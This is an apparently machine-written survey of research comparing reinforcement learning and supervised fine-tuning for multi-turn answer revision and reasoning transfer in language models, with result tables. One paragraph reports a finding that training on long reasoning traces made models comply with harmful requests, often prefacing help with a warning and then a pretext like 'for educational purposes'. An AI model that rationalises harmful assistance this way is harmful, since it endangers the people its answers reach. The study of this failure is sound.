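The first part applies only if the model finds the right answer, and t is the turn in which it does so. In the second part, E is the number of different answers given in T turns, and λ sets the penalty for repetition. With γ = 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.5 in the first turn and 0.125 in the third. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice before succeeding also loses λ/3.

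Multi-turn training raised success within five turns by up to 14%, but this figure compares the multi-turn model's five attempts with feedback to five independent attempts, without feedback, by the model trained with single-turn RL. When both models had five turns with feedback, the multi-turn model's advantage peaked at a little over 6% in relative terms. It also did at least as well as the single-turn model on first answers.

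Scores rose on most individual tests. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 79.7% to 88.5% on problems like those in training, from 93.0% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 32.0% to 40.8% on TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems. But Llama 3.2 3B fell from 44.5% to 39.8% on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

The multiple-choice scores need more caution. On MMLU, Qwen rose from 66.8% to 85.2%, but MMLU questions normally have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would always succeed within four attempts. On GPQA, a science test with four options, Qwen reached only 52.3%, whereas five random guesses would include the right option 76% of the time. Either Qwen still repeated many wrong answers outside mathematics, or the scoring program could not read some of its answers.

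Liu, Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with SFT. They considered SFT inapplicable because their data had only final answers, although the problems came from MetaMath, which includes worked solutions. Their experiment shows that RL on isolated problems has much the same weakness as SFT on isolated problems, but it does not show that only RL can fix that weakness.

### Why another team found no benefit

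Liu, Song and colleagues started from the same model and reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, they found that single-turn and multi-turn RL gave about the same accuracy over eight turns. When the models had to answer in one turn, those trained with multi-turn RL generally did worse.

The team tried three kinds of multi-turn training. In the first, the update covered every response in a successful conversation, including the wrong ones. In the second, it covered only the final response. The third also covered every response, but the reward for success in turn t was 1 / log₂(t + 1), which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The third method nearly removed the loss in single-turn accuracy, presumably because it gave a correct first answer a larger reward than a later one.

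PPO and GRPO, in the table, are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt.

| | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Training problems | Competition-style, from MetaMath | GSM8K |
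| Feedback | A request to try again | The answer is wrong or badly formatted; reflect and try again |
| Turns in the main test | 5 | 8 |
| Penalty for repeating an answer | Yes | No |
| Accuracy reported | Mainly the best checkpoints | Curves and averages over the whole of training |

The studies used models and feedback too similar to explain their disagreement. The choice of problems probably matters more. In the first team's results, single-turn RL already reached 93.0% on GSM8K, which left little room for multi-turn training to improve. The repetition penalty may also have helped, and averaging results over all of training penalises a method that starts slowly, even if it later catches up. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

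Liu, Song and colleagues measured single-turn accuracy by counting a problem as solved if any of eight independent answers was right. But they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the model should have written the same answer eight times. The score is therefore probably its accuracy with one answer.

For the model trained with single-turn RL, this score was about the same as its accuracy over eight turns. The team concludes that earlier wrong answers contribute little to later right ones. But if the score reflects one answer, seven more attempts with feedback hardly helped the model, as one would expect if it kept repeating itself. The models with multi-turn training started lower and finished level with it, so they gained more from the feedback. On this reading, the two teams' results agree on which models revise better and differ only on whether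 better revision raises final accuracy.

Liu, Song and colleagues also argue more generally that a mathematical problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model can discard a failed attempt and start again. This is a good reason to doubt that practice with retries is always necessary, but it doesn't apply when a user reveals the problem over several messages or asks a question that builds on an earlier answer.

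### The same test for both models

*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with PPO on 8,000 problems. One copy had a single attempt at each problem, and the other had between one and five, chosen at random, with the number remaining given in the prompt. The second copy received feedback after each failed attempt, which models in SCoRe do not, so repeating a wrong answer could not help it. In testing, both copies had the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

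Across five mathematical tests, a second attempt raised the multi-attempt model's average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, and four attempts raised it to 53.8%. A second attempt raised the single-attempt model's average only from 42.3% to 43.2%. These tests are much harder than GSM8K, so they left more room for improvement.

The researchers suggest that practice with several attempts may also improve first answers, but the evidence is weak. The multi-attempt model was ahead on only two of the five tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and its lead on AIME amounts to two of 30 problems. It was behind on MATH500 (73.4% to 75.4%) and OlympiadBench (33.9% to 37.5%).

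The advantage on second attempts is more convincing, and it fits the repetition that Liu, Wang and colleagues found. Like SFT, RL on isolated problems gives a model little practice in responding to "that's wrong". But in all three experiments, the feedback appears only after a wrong answer. The models may learn to change their answer whenever they receive such feedback, and none of these tests measures how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user questioned it.

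### Single-turn answers as anchors

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL and SFT on the same two kinds of conversation. In one, the user reveals a problem piece by piece, as in the experiments by Laban and colleagues. In the other, the user first states the whole problem with some wrong numbers, then corrects them one message at a time.

The researchers attribute failures in both settings to "contextual inertia", meaning that a model sticks to its earlier reasoning even when new information contradicts it. They had GPT-4o examine failed conversations about problems that the tested model usually solved when it received everything in one message. GPT-4o traced more than 70% of the errors to an earlier response rather than a new mistake in the last one. In one example, the model assumes that insurance will pay 80% of a medical bill, which the user never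 mentioned, and keeps that assumption after the user supplies the last fact.

The models mostly retained their ability to solve the problems. Revealing a problem piece by piece lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average when the model had one attempt at the final response, but by less than 7% when it had eight.

The remedy uses the model's own single-turn behaviour as a guide. The researchers keep only conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the complete problem in one message. They then train it with GRPO on the final response, with the reward

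R = V + α × A

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The anchor reward, A, measures how probable the response would be if the original model had received the complete problem at once. It is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a three-token response had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, A would be (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71. With eight responses per conversation, α is 1/8, so a wrong response can never earn more than a correct one.

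For the SFT baseline, Chen and colleagues paired the same kind of conversation with a correct response to the complete problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematical problems. "GRPO" is RL without the anchor reward.

| Model | Conversation | No training | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Facts added | 49.3 | 54.6 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Facts corrected | 60.3 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
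| Qwen2.5 7B | Facts added | 63.8 | 74.0 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Facts corrected | 66.9 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Facts added | 77.2 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Facts corrected | 81.4 | 80.9 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts added | 47.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts corrected | 58.5 | 51.9 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

When facts arrived one at a time, SFT improved all four models by 5 to 10 points, so models can learn from conversations through SFT, as they did in the TurnWise experiments. But when the user corrected earlier facts, SFT lowered accuracy in three of the four models, though only by half a point for Qwen3 4B. Ordinary GRPO improved every model in both settings, so the training method matters as well as the format of the data.

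The design of the SFT data may explain part of the difference. The target responses came from a setting in which the problem was complete and correct from the start, so they never show the model withdrawing an earlier claim. For the Qwen models, four-fifths of the training conversations involved added facts and only one-fifth involved corrections. GRPO also generated eight responses to each conversation, while SFT had one fixed target. SFT might do better with a larger, more balanced dataset.

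Anchors improved on ordinary GRPO in seven of the eight rows. They also helped with programming, although all the training conversations were mathematical. When the user revealed a programming task piece by piece, Qwen3 4B solved 37.0% of the tasks without training, 44.4% after SFT, 47.2% after GRPO and 55.2% with anchors. Accuracy on complete mathematical problems hardly changed. The researchers would also have needed to train the same models on isolated problems with both SFT and RL to fully separate the effect of the method from that of the format.

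### SFT on long reasoning traces

SFT usually looks weakest when the target responses are short, as in the card game Chu and colleagues used. A long reasoning trace also contains false starts, checks and changes of approach before the final solution. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SFT on such traces generalises to other subjects.

The researchers fine-tuned several pretrained models on 20,480 mathematical problems for eight epochs, or 640 steps. They used reasoning traces generated by Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct final answers. The next table gives Qwen3-14B's scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

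| Steps | MATH500 | Programming | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average GPQA response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. Early in training, the model had learned to write at length but not to reach a conclusion, so many of its responses probably hit the 32,768-token limit before giving an answer. After 80 steps, or one pass through the data, instruction-following was still below its starting level, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that SFT had damaged it.

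Training repeatedly on a small set of traces helped more than training once on a larger set. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly when training ran for 16 epochs with a high learning rate that never decreased.

### Four datasets and a toy game

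To find out which part of the data mattered, Ren and colleagues trained the same models on three other sets of about 20,000 examples. One keeps the mathematical problems and final solutions but removes the reasoning before them. Another, from the NuminaMath collection, pairs the same problems with short human-written solutions, some of which skip steps. The last contains long traces by Qwen3-32B for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

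| Training data | MATH500 | Programming | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, traces removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on reasoning traces from Countdown, a game that involves only simple arithmetic, raised the model's score on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 53.0%. It also improved MATH500 scores more than training on mathematical problems with the traces removed. The model can't have learned any science from the game, so it must have learned something about how to work on a problem, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Instruction-following fell slightly, however.

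Training on NuminaMath lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 38.4%. This drop is uncertain, because the test is small and the paper gives the untrained model's score as 41.8% in other tables. The fall in programming, from 37.5% to 20.4%, is much clearer. Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to poor solutions, since the set with traces removed contains the same problems and did not cause similar damage. But the solutions in the two sets also have different authors, and a smaller Qwen3 model may learn more easily from text written by a larger Qwen3 model.

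The benefit of long traces also depended on the model. With identical data, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less than the one with 14 billion, and the one with 1.7 billion barely improved or got worse. On one number problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, without checking any of them, until it ran out of space. Size isn't the only factor, because Countdown raised the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, by less than a point.

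Training on long traces made all three models tested much more likely to comply with a set of 300 harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when the researchers removed the traces from the training data. The models often began with a warning, then justified helping with phrases such as "for educational purposes". A program that searches for such phrases found this pattern in 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. Longer responses have more room for these phrases, so the counts may exaggerate the difference, but the rise in harmful answers doesn't depend on those counts.

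Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. This doesn't establish that SFT is the better method, because the runs used different amounts of computation and only the SFT run used a stronger model's solutions.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually learns from several responses to each problem, while SFT often has only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this difference explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems with GRPO, which raised its average score on 12 tests of general reasoning from 33.8% to 43.8%. They then built SFT datasets from the same problems.

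With one correct answer per problem, SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics but not in general reasoning. Training on answers from the RL-trained model worked better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B. The best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then matched the amount of SFT data to that of RL. Training on as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, brought SFT close to RL in general reasoning. Adding about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, to match RL's total number of responses, closed the gap. SFT did better than RL when trained on the same total, with 90% of the answers from RL and 10% from Qwen3-14B. On Qwen3-8B, the best mixture only about equalled RL (42.6% against 42.5%).

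The SFT loss therefore doesn't prevent a model from applying its reasoning to new subjects. But the best datasets for Qwen2.5-7B consisted mostly of answers from a model trained with RL, so, as with Sokoban, a developer would still need to run RL first.

Some of the gap between SFT and RL also seems to come from the form of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%, but the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored only 1.1%. That is far below the score expected from guessing, so the model probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept. If so, this is a failure of out-of-format generalisation, even though the test involves no conversation.

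Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in the training responses, and found 138. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on MMLU-Pro. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that SFT fails on methods that are too rare in its data, whereas RL learns all the correct methods equally. This contrasts with the argument that RL concentrates a model's answers. However, the proof leaves out the random sampling that can lead real RL to favour a few responses, so it doesn't show that RL preserves variety in practice.

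Neither Ren and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested multi-turn conversation, so their papers are evidence only of transfer across subjects. Every test prompt in Ren and colleagues' work on reasoning traces is a single user message, and the one task involving a dialogue puts all of it in that message. The benchmarks that Hou and colleagues report individually also consist of isolated questions.

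Long reasoning does seem to raise absolute accuracy in conversation. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B that can reason at length or answer directly. When the user revealed mathematical problems piece by piece, the model solved 78.8% with long reasoning and 67.0% without, although with long reasoning it could also write eight times as many tokens. Training it on conversations, using RL with anchors, raised its accuracy with long reasoning to 92.0%, even though the training used only direct answers.
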